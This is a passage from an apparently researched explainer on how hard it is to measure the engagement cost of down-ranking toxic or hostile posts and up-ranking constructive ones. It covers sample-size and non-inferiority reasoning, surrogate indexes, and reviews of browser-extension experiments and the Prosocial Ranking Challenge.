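Regression adjustment avoids the problem by estimating from the data how much of the earlier difference to subtract. It leaves a variance of (1 − ρ²)σ², or 0.36σ² when ρ = 0.8. This reduces a standard deviation of 30 minutes to 18.

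### How many users does it take?

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. By convention, "usually" means 80% of the time, and "find" means a result that would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. For two equal groups, the number of users needed in each is about

n = 16 × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of use and d is the effect to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the 5% rule and 0.84 from the 80% rule.

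If a platform's users spend an average of 20 minutes a day on it, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, a 1% loss is 0.2 minutes. Detecting that loss requires 16 × 900 / 0.04 = 360,000 users in each group.

| Change in active time to detect | Users per group | Users per group if earlier use correlates 0.8 with later use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (2 minutes) | 3,600 | 1,300 |
| 1% (12 seconds) | 360,000 | 130,000 |
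| 0.3% (3.6 seconds) | 4 million | 1.4 million |
| 0.1% (1.2 seconds) | 36 million | 13 million |

Detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many users. Distinguishing the feed at its peak from the poorly tuned one, a difference of 0.3 points, would take millions of people per group, which is feasible for a large platform but not for a university.

A study with 360 people per group has a thousandth as many as one with 360,000, so its minimum detectable effect is √1000 times as large, at 31.6%, or more than six minutes a day. Adjusting for earlier use reduces it to 19%. The part of the X experiment that reduced hostility was about this size, with 727 people split between two groups. Piccardi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a change of 2 degrees in how warmly people felt toward the other party, on a 100-point scale. That was sensible for a study of polarization,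 but the sample is too small to measure the cost.

The figures for a real study could be better or worse than these. In the X experiment, participants spent an average of 43.8 minutes a day on the feed, but half of them spent less than 19.2. A few heavy users raise both the average and the standard deviation. Researchers can reduce the influence of heavy users by capping extreme values or using logarithms, but the result is then closer to the change for a typical user. A platform's revenue depends on total minutes, and heavy users contribute the most to that total.

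Running the study for longer helps only up to a point, because more days average out each person's busy and quiet weeks but not the differences between people. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has 1.6 million daily records of active time, but they come from 9,386 people.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no cost"

With 360 people per group and no adjustment, the 95% confidence interval for the change in active time (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) extends about 22 percentage points either side of the estimate. If such a study finds no difference, the ranking might still have cut active time by a fifth, which would be a large loss for a platform.

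In the 2024 draft of the X experiment, people who saw less hostility reshared 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, against 4.96%. Those rates are 38% and 16% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues concluded that any effect on engagement would be small. Their data were too noisy to support that conclusion, and the published version does report less time spent. It also reports slightly higher reshare and like rates than in the control group, so even the direction of the effect on those rates was uncertain.

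When a small study does find a significant loss, it is likely to overstate it. With 360 people per group, an estimate must be at least 22% to be significant. If the true loss is 2%, any significant loss reported by a study of this size is at least eleven times the true one.

To claim that the cost is small, researchers need a non-inferiority test. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. They can claim that the cost is below the margin only if the whole confidence interval is below it. The hypothetical results below use a margin of 2%.

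| Estimated change in active time | 95% confidence interval | Is there a significant loss? | Is the loss shown to be below 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | −1.5% to −0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| −1% | −9% to +7% | No | No |
| 0% | −0.6% to +0.6% | No | Yes |
| −3% | −4.5% to −1.5% | Yes | No |

The first two rows have the same estimate. The platform knows from the first row that it will lose some engagement and that the loss is acceptable. It learns almost nothing from the second, although a headline writer might describe that result as "no effect on engagement".

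Ruling out a 1% loss when the true loss is zero takes as many users as detecting a 1% loss, which is 360,000 per group for the platform in the example. If the true loss is 0.5%, ruling out a 1% loss takes four times as many users, because halving the gap between the true loss and 1% quadruples the required sample.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranker that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones changed total active time across the three sites by −0.06 minutes a day, on an average of 8.55. The standard error was 0.145 minutes, which gives an interval from about −4.0% to +2.6%. The study therefore gives evidence against a loss of more than 4%, but it can't rule out a loss of 2%. Stray and colleagues calculated the standard errors with a method that allows for links between days and between users, and chose it partly to increase statistical power. Experiments that randomize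 people more often cluster standard errors by person, which could give a wider interval here.

### Measuring what users learn

A two-week test can be large enough to detect a tiny effect and still mispredict the effect over the following year, partly because users learn. Someone who sees a lot of clickbait may come to trust the whole feed less and click on fewer good posts too.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people using Google learn to ignore search ads if the ads are poor and to notice them if they are useful. Two groups first get different versions of the product for weeks or months, and then both get the same version. Any difference that remains between the groups must come from what they learned earlier.

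Suppose a platform demotes clickbait for one group of users for three months, and during that time they click on 4% fewer posts than the control group. The platform then returns both groups to the old ranking, and the first group clicks on 3% more posts than the control group. Users' learning added about 3%, so the immediate effect of the demotion must have been close to −7%. A two-week test would have shown a drop of about 7%, because users would hardly have begun to learn.

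The method still needs a long first phase, and the second phase has to be short because people start to unlearn as soon as both groups get the same version. The result is also harder to interpret for a personalized feed than for search ads. After three months, the platform's ranker has learned from the two groups' different behaviour, so it will show them different posts even under the same formula. The remaining difference between the groups then reflects both the users' learning and the ranker's.

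### Predicting the long run from the short run

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the surrogate index to estimate long-run effects without waiting for them. An analyst takes older data in which the long-run outcome is known and fits a model that predicts it from short-run measures. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in a new short experiment and compares the average prediction in the treatment and control groups.

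For example, a platform might find in last year's data that

active days in month six = 2 + 0.8 × active days in the first two weeks + 0.05 × comments in the first two weeks

It now tests a toxicity penalty for two weeks. Both groups are active on 8 days, but the penalty group writes 8 comments per user, compared with 10 in the control group. The index is 8.9 days for the control group and 8.8 for the penalty group, so the predicted long-run cost is 0.1 days, or 1.1%.

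The key assumption is that the short-run measures capture every way the change affects the long run. Suppose people with the penalty also grow to like the platform more, which adds 0.15 active days in month six without affecting their first two weeks. The true effect is then a gain of 0.05 days, and the index has the wrong sign.

The weights in the formula must also measure causal effects. People with a lot of free time both comment more and come back more, so some of the 0.05 may reflect free time rather than comments. If one extra comment adds only 0.02 days, the predicted cost should have been 0.04 days. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on the radio service Pandora, which varied how many ads listeners heard. Methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates of the ads' long-run effect, and sometimes got its sign wrong.

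The third assumption is that last year's relationship still holds in the new experiment. This assumption can fail when a team starts to aim at the short-run measure. For example, if people who return after a week tend to stay, a team could send everyone a notification on day seven, which would raise the measure without making anyone more likely to stay.

### How well does the index work?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked the method against 200 past tests that compared a total of 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They used the simplest kind of index, which predicts an outcome only from earlier values of the same outcome. They predicted the 63-day average from the first 14 days of each test, then compared the resulting conclusion with the one from the full 63 days.

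Predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the 63-day results about 95% of the time on whether an effect was significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed that often. The first 14 days are also part of the outcome, making up 22% of the period being predicted.

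Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were also clear improvements at 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of all the clear improvements.

Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests would let Netflix run 53% more of them, which could make up for the missed improvements. That reasoning suits a company with hundreds of interchangeable ideas, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how much one particular civility term reduces engagement.

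### When the index fails for a societal goal

Most participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. But they said opposite signs are more common in a few cases, including changes to content quality signals, aggressive monetization in games, and some pricing experiments. Many societal goals enter the ranking as quality signals, so they are among the cases where a short test is least reliable.

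In most ranking experiments, the version that gets more clicks is also the one people prefer, so clicks predict retention. Demoting clickbait can reduce clicks without reducing retention. An index trained on ordinary experiments would then wrongly predict that more users will leave.

The basic surrogate index suits a treatment that ends before the short-run measures are collected, such as a training course. A permanent ranking change, such as a toxicity penalty, keeps altering the feed long after the test ends. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, extend the method to such changes by including the continuing treatment in the model, along with user attributes and short-run measures. This still requires assumptions about how the change will act in months nobody has observed.

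Surrogate estimates often have narrow confidence intervals, which can mislead because they account for random variation in the short-run measures but not for the chance that the assumptions are false. A platform might use an index to report a cost of 0.2%, give or take 0.1%, when the true effect is a gain.

Workshop participants preferred to learn the weights from past long-running experiments, because random assignment removes confounders such as free time. The analyst compares the short-run and long-run effects of many such experiments and looks for a pattern, but chance can also create one. If a group happens to contain more heavy users, both its clicks in week one and its sessions in month six will be high, even if the new version did nothing. Short-run and long-run results would therefore rise and fall together across a set of experiments even if none had a true effect.

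One remedy is to split the users of each experiment randomly into two halves, and measure the short-run effect in one and the long-run effect in the other. Both halves reflect the effect of the treatment, but they don't share the chance variation that comes from which users are in each. Larger experiments also help. Sigerson and colleagues cite Chou's *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), among other work, as showing that the best short-run measure depends on the experiment's size. A large experiment can use a measure that responds weakly but follows the long-run goal closely, while a small one needs a measure that responds strongly.

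The index requires long experiments, at least one for each measure in it. Participants thought an index works well only for experiments like those it was trained on. Weights learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a ranking test. So a platform that has never run a long test of a civility term has nothing suitable to train on, and would have to run one to find out whether its index works.

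## What happens when hostile or toxic posts are hidden or moved down?

On Facebook, people who saw fewer toxic posts scrolled less and saw fewer ads. On Twitter, now X, the loss was smaller or harder to detect. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments that used browser extensions to change people's own feeds. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down on X for a week.

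### Hiding toxic text for six weeks

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at American desktop users. They told potential recruits that the extension might change what appeared on a page but didn't mention toxicity, so people who dislike insults had no special reason to sign up. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did. Then, without notice, it began hiding toxic posts, comments and replies for 391 participants, while the other 351 kept their normal feeds.

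An open-source classifier called Detoxify scored each piece of text from 0 to 1, estimating the share of human raters who would call it toxic. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, usually within half a second, and the content below moved up to fill the gap. This removed 7.2% of what Twitter delivered, 4.9% of what Facebook delivered and 6.3% of the comments on YouTube, where the extension could not score the videos themselves. The average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%, but the extension did not change what they saw on their phones. Including the phone use participants reported, it hid about 4.4% of everything they would have seen on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook.

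The table gives the estimated change in each measure as a share of its average, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the researchers' standard errors.

| Measure, per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9% (−15 to −4) | −1% (−10 to +7) | −7% (−13 to −1) |
| Posts and comments delivered | −23% (−30 to −16) | 0% (−8 to +9) | −5% (−14 to +4) |
| Ads delivered | −27% (−36 to −17) | −6% (−12 to +1) | Not measured |
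| Comment sections opened | −24% (−34 to −15) | −13% (−20 to −7) | Not measured |
| Reactions and posts | −10% (−21 to +1) | +4% (−5 to +14) | +36% (−1 to +72) |

The counts of posts and ads include the ones the extension hid, so hiding can't have directly lowered the counts. On Facebook, they fell because people stopped scrolling sooner or opened the site less.

Active time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day from an average of 14.3, or 9.2%, while the number of ads shown fell by about three times that percentage. Facebook places ads between posts, and it delivered 25% fewer posts in the feed. People spent longer on each post, so a platform that tracked only active time would have underestimated the loss of ad space.

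On Twitter, total time spent hardly changed, but people started 1.4 fewer sessions a day, a fall of 24%. They also opened fewer comment sections, but reacted and posted about as much as before. This suggests that toxic posts mainly attract private reading rather than reactions such as likes, which friends can see and which look like approval.

The researchers combined nine measures into one engagement index, which fell by 0.054 standard deviations (SD) (interval 0.034 to 0.074). A narrower index, which they had specified before the experiment, fell by 0.032 SD (0.007 to 0.057). These figures look tiny because social media use varies so much from person to person that even the 9.2% fall in time on Facebook is only 0.04 SD. The loss stayed about the same from week to week, so people were neither getting used to the cleaner feed nor tiring of it.

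Most of the loss came from people who had seen a lot of toxic content before the experiment. The index fell by 0.094 SD among people above the median for prior exposure and by 0.018 SD among the rest, and the smaller drop is not clearly different from zero. If a platform's ranker already shows people what they respond to, the first group probably likes toxic content more, or at least finds it harder to ignore.

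### How firm is the loss?

The intervals in the table depend on how the standard errors are calculated. Someone who uses Facebook heavily on Monday probably does so on Tuesday too, so 56 days of data from one person contain much less information than one day from each of 56 people. Clustering standard errors by person accounts for this, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a method that relies on having many days of data and reported clustered errors as a check.

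With clustering, the confidence interval for the overall index runs from a fall of 0.113 SD to a rise of 0.005, so the result is significant only at the 10% level. The fall on Facebook remains significant at the 5% level, but the falls on Twitter and YouTube do not. The standard error for Facebook's index is 2.7 times as large as it is without clustering. If the standard error for time on Facebook grew by the same factor, the interval around the estimate of −1.3 minutes would run from −3.5 to +0.8.

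The evidence for a loss of engagement is therefore fairly good for Facebook and weak for the other two sites. The May 2026 revision of the paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still reports that hiding toxic content reduced time spent, content consumption and ad impressions.

### Where the time went, and what it was worth

The extension also timed visits to 38 other social sites where it hid nothing. People in the treatment group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on these sites, a rise of 22% (interval 3% to 41%). Nearly all of the increase was on other social media, such as Reddit, rather than messaging apps. They spent about two minutes a day less in total on the three sites where the extension hid posts, so the best estimate is that most of that time went to competitors.

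If only one platform hides toxic posts, it may lose users' time to rivals that don't, while those users spend almost as long on social media as before. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025), in *Toxic Content and Engagement*, infer that regulation pushes users toward less regulated sites. If every large platform hid toxic posts at once, people would have fewer places to go and each platform might lose less of their time, but the experiment could not test this.

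When people saw less toxic content, the average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. With errors clustered by person, the intervals are roughly 3% to 56% for Facebook and 7% to 44% for Twitter. The extension did not change what participants wrote, so they must have changed what they posted or which conversations they joined. If a platform hid toxic posts for everyone, users would write fewer of them, leaving less to hide. The experiment missed nearly all of this feedback effect because most of the posts participants saw came from people outside the experiment.

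Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put the lost ad revenue at $440, for all users over the six weeks. The figure is easy to reproduce approximately from their estimates and 2022 ad prices:

Facebook: 2.3 ads × 638 users × 42 days × $6.72 per thousand = $414

Twitter: 0.56 ads × 742 users × 42 days × $1.74 per thousand = $30

That is about 1.5 cents a day for each Facebook user and a tenth of a cent for each Twitter user. The calculation assumes the extension hid toxic posts for everyone, though only about half were in that group. It also counts only desktop use.

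Nearly all of the total comes from Facebook, where the extension could not identify ads directly. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model to recognize ads from the text of a post. In a small test of about 60 posts, the model found 89.5% of the ads and never mislabelled an ordinary post.

The estimate also holds ad prices fixed. With 27% fewer ads to sell, Facebook would have to charge about 36% more per ad to earn the same from these users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt that advertisers would pay much more for a less toxic feed. After Elon Musk took over Twitter in late 2022, many advertisers worried about appearing beside offensive posts, and the average price of a thousand ad impressions fell from $1.75 to $0.68. By 2024 it had risen to $2.23. These price changes are only suggestive, because many other things about Twitter changed in those years.

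### Was toxicity the cause?

Hiding posts that a ranker picked for engagement could reduce use whether or not the posts are toxic, and the experiment had no group for whom the extension hid random posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues respond that moving away from an engagement-based ranking doesn't always reduce use. They cite a 2020 experiment in which Facebook showed people less content from politically like-minded sources and time spent did not change. But that experiment didn't test the effect of hiding random posts, so we can't infer from it how doing so would have affected their own participants.

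The size of the effect is better evidence. The extension hid 4.9% of Facebook content, and the amount of content delivered fell by 23%, so people went without nearly five other items for each one hidden. That is a larger drop than one would expect from replacing a few posts with slightly less engaging ones, unless the hidden posts were unusually good at keeping people on the site. Hiding may also have damaged conversations. For example, the extension hid a toxic comment together with its visible replies, which could make the rest of a discussion less worth reading.

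Participants do not seem to have switched to their phones, where they could still see everything. For most participants, the researchers had data on what they posted from Twitter's phone app on at least some days. Posts from phones fell by 31% and reposts by 61%. These falls are surprisingly large, given that the intervention didn't change the phone app and that total reactions and posts on desktop didn't fall, so they may be partly noise. No comparable data exist for Facebook, where the loss was largest.

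The other checks found little. The platforms kept sending equally toxic content to both groups, with average scores of 0.063 and 0.064, so the rankers had not adapted to the hiding. GPT-4o sorted the content people saw into 26 topics. Only personal finance and film and television changed significantly, and one or two topics would do so by chance. The share of political content didn't change. In the treatment group, 91% of people stayed to the end, compared with 87.5% in the control group, so hiding posts didn't drive people out of the study.

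A separate survey experiment tested whether toxicity itself increases engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 4,120 American adults on Prolific, a site for paid survey participants, for what looked like a trial of a transcription job. Participants typed out two practice posts, the second of which was either toxic or a milder version of almost the same length. In one pair of versions, the toxic post stated hatred toward Black people and the milder one made the same statement about Mondays. In the other, the milder post replaced a profane insult with "You are very misguided." Participants could click a link under the post to see three comments, but received no extra pay for doing so.

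Toxic posts raised the share of participants who opened the comments by 6.1 percentage points (interval 3.2 to 9.0), or 18% of the average rate of 34%. The hateful post raised it by 9.4 points and the profane one by 2.8, though the estimate for the profane post was not clearly different from zero. Participants remembered toxic and mild posts equally well, so the toxic ones were not simply getting more attention.

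The survey did not use a feed, so its result cannot come from disturbing an optimized one. The result also matches the field finding that people opened fewer comment sections when they saw less toxicity. But the survey compares only two pairs of posts, and people's curiosity about a shocking sentence may fade after they have seen many.

### Are people better off seeing less of it?

The evidence is mixed on whether removing toxic posts makes people better off and so wins back some of the lost use over time.

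In the survey, participants named the lowest payment they would accept to transcribe 100 similar posts. The lowest bidder would get the job at the second-lowest price, so it made sense to bid honestly. People who had seen the hateful post asked for $0.62 more (an interval from $0.03 to $1.21) on an average of $13.61. That suggests they found such posts unpleasant, even though they had opened the comments more often. But the difference was no longer significant when the pilot study was left out, or when only people who had passed every comprehension check were included. The profane post didn't change how much people asked for. Participants rated the profane post as more entertaining than its mild version, but the hateful post as less entertaining than its own.

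Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that hiding toxic posts can worsen people's mental health. They used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit, and analysed 664 people over six weeks. Among people who had toxic posts hidden, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD (0.05 to 0.25), and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. They also reported more loneliness. The effect was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit and larger for those who mainly used Facebook or X. It was also larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal accounts. The researchers think hiding a friend's angry post also hides what the people around you are arguing about.

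This experiment did include a group for whom the extension hid posts at random, and their symptoms didn't change, so the toxicity of the hidden posts mattered, not just the hiding. Still, the analysis covers fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled. The study also can't show how hiding toxic posts affects engagement, because it has no data on what people did before the hiding began and was too small to measure changes in use.

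These results give a platform little reason to expect users to return out of gratitude for a less toxic feed. Users might react differently to moderation they can see. Jimenez Duran's *Toxicity threshold* points to other experiments in which content moderation increased engagement, perhaps because people like to see rule-breakers punished. In the hiding experiment, toxic posts disappeared without explanation and the people who wrote them faced no penalty.

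### Moving hostile political posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues studied a narrower kind of content, hostile political posts. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and whose feeds were at least 5% political. A language model checked each political post for eight traits, such as hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four. Before the experiment, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

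After three days of recording, the extension changed the feeds for seven days. In one experiment with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of them. It moved an average of about 85 posts per person per day, with a median of 22. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds. Moving posts down cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, and adding them raised it by 23%.

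People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale (0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). In short surveys placed in the feed, people also reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts.

The 2024 draft reported no significant effects on engagement, whether measured by how often people opened X, time spent, new posts, replies, likes per post or reshares per post. People with less hostile feeds opened X 1.49 times a day, against 1.53 in the control group. People with more hostile feeds liked 5.46% of posts, against 4.48%, and reshared 1.07%, against 0.52%, but the sample was so small that even this doubling of the reshare rate could have been chance.

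In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues), published in *Science* in November 2025, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on them and saw and liked fewer posts, but had slightly higher engagement rates per post, according to ScienceBlog. The Decoder also reports less time and fewer likes. The abstract of the 2024 draft had instead said that the changes didn't significantly affect reshare and like rates. The published abstract no longer mentions engagement.

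The experiment was the same, but the choice of measures was at least part of what changed. The draft gave figures for sessions and rates. The data released with *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* also include the total number of posts each person viewed, liked and reposted, with a value for each from the three days before the feed changed.

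The like rate was lower than the control group's in the draft but slightly higher in the published article, and a different choice of measures can't explain this. One possible reason is that the groups already differed before the change. For example, if a treatment group's like rate rose from 4.0% to 4.15% while the control group's rose from 4.9% to 4.96%, the treatment group would have the lower rate but the larger increase. Those starting rates are invented, however, and the draft found no significant effect even after adjusting for earlier behaviour.

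### What happens on a fixed feed

The classifier that Piccardi and colleagues used came from earlier lab work by Jia and colleagues (2023), *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. That study gave people a fixed set of posts and made hostile ones less prominent in the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues note that this reduced partisan hostility in the lab, as it later did on X. Jia and colleagues found no loss of engagement.

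Like other lab studies, a fixed-feed study can't show whether people would come back the next day. Participants all get the same limited set of posts, so they can't keep scrolling for another half hour. They also can't leave for Reddit and still complete the study. The study can still measure changes in how people respond to the posts they see.

If the participants on X had behaved the same way with a fixed feed, researchers would have recorded the higher rates per post but missed the fall in posts seen. The lab result is therefore evidence that people don't need hostility to like or share things, but it provides little evidence about time spent, retention or ads.

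### Why the results seemed to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between the toxicity experiment and the X experiment disappears when the comparison is limited to Twitter. The large losses in the toxicity experiment came from Facebook. On Twitter, hiding toxic posts changed active time by −1%, with an interval from −10% to +7%, which is consistent with either a noticeable loss or none. The 2024 draft of the X experiment also found no significant change in time.

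It is less clear that Facebook users react differently from Twitter users. The engagement index fell by 0.063 SD on Facebook and 0.030 SD on Twitter, each with a standard error of about 0.03 (clustered by person), so the gap could easily be chance. Twitter also changed between the experiments. By 2024 it was X, with a new owner, new rules and probably a different mix of users than in 2022.

The share of the feed affected explains little about how much engagement fell. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of the feed on X, a larger share than the toxicity filter hid on any site. In the toxicity experiment, Facebook lost the most engagement even though the filter hid the smallest share of content there.

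For a typical user, moving posts down had nearly the same effect as hiding them. Jia told Northeastern University that the team didn't remove any posts. But exposure fell by 91% because most people never scrolled far enough to reach the posts that the extension had pushed down.

The replacement posts may matter more. Piccardi and colleagues found that people engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. Before the experiment, 32% of the feed was political, and about a third of that was hostile. If the posts that moved up were typical of the rest, about a quarter of them were political, so the political share of the feed would have fallen from 32% to about 25%. Part of any loss on X may therefore come from showing people less politics while they were following a campaign closely. A ranker that replaced each hostile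 political post with a moderate one might lose less. In the toxicity experiment, however, the topics people saw hardly changed, so a loss of politics can't explain the fall on Facebook.

The two experiments had similar numbers of people, but the toxicity experiment tracked each person for eight weeks rather than ten days, and its two-week baseline measured normal use better than the other's three-day baseline. Its main intervals were also calculated by the less cautious method, which partly explains why one experiment found a significant loss and the other did not.

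The choice of measures explains more of the difference between the two experiments. In the toxicity experiment, the clearest losses were in scrolling, opening comments and seeing ads, while the changes in reactions were uncertain. The draft of the X experiment gave its most detailed results for likes and reshares per post, the measures least likely to reveal such losses. Once the published version counted posts viewed, the two experiments showed effects in the same direction. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a more diverse feed on Bluesky cut exposure to toxic content while preserving users' enjoyment, but this doesn't rule out a loss of engagement, since people can enjoy a feed just as much while spending less time on it.

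Both extensions removed nearly all of the posts they targeted from view, so they tested something close to a filter or a very large weight. If engagement changes little near its peak, a penalty that cut exposure to toxic posts by a tenth might reduce engagement by far less than a tenth of the drop these experiments found, but neither experiment varied the strength of the penalty. The arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up showed no clear loss of active time, but it changed two things at once.

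## What happens when constructive posts and reliable news are moved up?

In the largest field experiment of this kind, people whose feeds favoured constructive posts spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X. Their active time across the three sites fell by about 2%, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 5%.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a contest for better ways to rank social media. It drew 21 entries, which judges cut to eight finalists and then to three winners. Moehring's plan to move down links to publishers with low credibility was a finalist but didn't win. Stray and colleagues added two rankers of their own, built on classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for the tests of those two. They tested all five rankers on 9,386 American desktop users around the 2024 election. One-seventh of the participants got each ranker, and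 the other two-sevenths kept the platforms' own rankings.

| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by six constructive traits, including curiosity, compassion and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted points for traits such as insults, moral outrage and fearmongering |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat |
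| Diverse Approval | Replaced all posts about politics or social issues with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed |

The two bridging rankers only reordered the batch of posts the platform had sent. They moved a typical post by about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50. Their formulas had no term for engagement, so engagement affected the feed only through the platform's choice of posts for the batch. This is a much larger change than adding a small civility term to a value model.

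### Changes in use and attitudes

The table shows the main usage results. The percentages and 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published estimates, standard errors and averages. "Actions" are likes, comments, shares and similar events.

| Site | Average minutes a day | Change in minutes | Change in active time | Change in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.64 | −0.37 | −6.5% (−11.1 to −2.0) | −6% (−11 to −1) |
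| X | 2.98 | +0.32 | +10.7% (+5.6 to +15.8) | +20% (+12 to +29) |
| Reddit | 1.83 | −0.20 | −10.7% (−18.4 to −3.0) | −14% (−43 to +15) |
| All three | 8.66 | −0.19 | −2.1% (−4.6 to +0.3) | +2% (−2 to +6) |

The averages for the three sites add up to more than the combined average, so the combined measure must count some time differently.

The rankers also reduced affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. An index of it fell by 0.027 SD (interval 0.004 to 0.051). On a 100-point scale, the gap shrank by 1.5 degrees from an average of 40. About half the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler toward their own side. The experiment changed only desktop feeds, and about half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so most of what participants saw on social media was probably unchanged.

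People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD (0.014 to 0.062). This experience index covers whether they had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. Wellbeing, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

Stray and colleagues present the changes in use as averages over all five rankers, but those averages match the results for the two bridging rankers alone to within about 0.001 minutes. This is probably because the regression compares use on the same calendar day among people who enrolled on the same date and had the same number of days of treatment. For most of the control group, the researchers counted days of treatment from early September, when the bridging rankers started. The other three rankers started in October,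 so most of their users had no match in the control group and had almost no influence on the estimate.

A simple average of the five separate results gives a fall of 5% on Facebook and 7% on Reddit, a rise of 4% on X, and a fall of 1% overall. The rise on X is less than half the published figure. The survey results come from a different regression and don't have this problem.

### Differences between the rankers

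The separate results for active time are:

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −6% (−12 to +1) | +5% (−1 to +11) | −11% (−23 to +2) | −3% (−7 to 0) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −7% (−11 to −2) | +16% (+10 to +22) | −12% (−19 to −5) | −1% (−4 to +3) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −8% (−11 to −5) | +12% (+7 to +18) | −8% (−17 to +1) | +1% (−2 to +4) |
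| Add News | −7% (−10 to −4) | +6% (0 to +13) | −2% (−9 to +5) | 0% (−4 to +4) |
| Diverse Approval | +1% (−2 to +4) | −17% (−22 to −12) | +1% (−4 to +5) | −4% (−7 to 0) |

Diverse Approval was an exception. It cut time on X by a sixth and actions there by 24%, but didn't reduce time on Facebook. One possible reason is that it replaced every political post, while Challenging Stereotypes replaced only a fifth of the feed. It also drew the replacements from one pool for all users, so people who used X to follow politics got generic posts instead of the political ones X had picked for them. The change might matter less on Facebook, where people may care less about politics.

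The result is limited evidence about posts that both parties actually approve of, because the ranker relied on a language model's predictions of what an average Democrat and an average Republican would find valuable, and the team did not systematically check those predictions. The team also changed the ranker's settings several times during the experiment.

Only two of the five rankers significantly reduced polarization. "Add News" lowered the polarization index by 0.044 SD and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" lowered it by 0.042 SD, but the experiment was too small to show that they worked better than the other three. The second ranker looks better for a platform because it caused no clear fall in total time and no significant change in people's reported experience (−0.016 SD), while "Add News" worsened reported experience by 0.068 SD.

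Challenging Stereotypes worsened reported experience almost as much, by 0.064 SD, but it raised actions on X by 39%. A platform that looked only at clicks and replies would have counted it as a success. Ranking Challenge suggests that the rankers may have made the experience worse partly because the team could not test and improve them with users first.

### Did the rankers avoid sacrificing engagement?

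The paper's subtitle, "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement", is wrong on the paper's own figures for Facebook and Reddit, where the bridging rankers reduced active time by 6.5% and 10.7% respectively. It is more defensible for the three sites combined. But Facebook's owner earns nothing when its users spend more time on X, so a platform wouldn't base a decision on the combined figure.

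Even the combined figure depends on a small group of people. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week before the experiment, they lost only a tenth of their daily records, but the rise on X disappeared. Among the remaining participants, total time on the three sites fell by 0.43 minutes a day (0.22 to 0.63). That is about 5% of the full sample's average, and probably a larger share of the remaining participants' own average.

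The effects also differed by sex and party. Women spent 0.73 minutes a day less on the three sites, while men spent about 0.32 minutes more. People who weren't Democrats spent 0.69 minutes less, and Democrats' time hardly changed. The difference by party is less certain. Democrats and people leaning Democratic made up 62% of the sample. With an even split, the same estimates would give a drop of about 0.33 minutes a day, or 4%.

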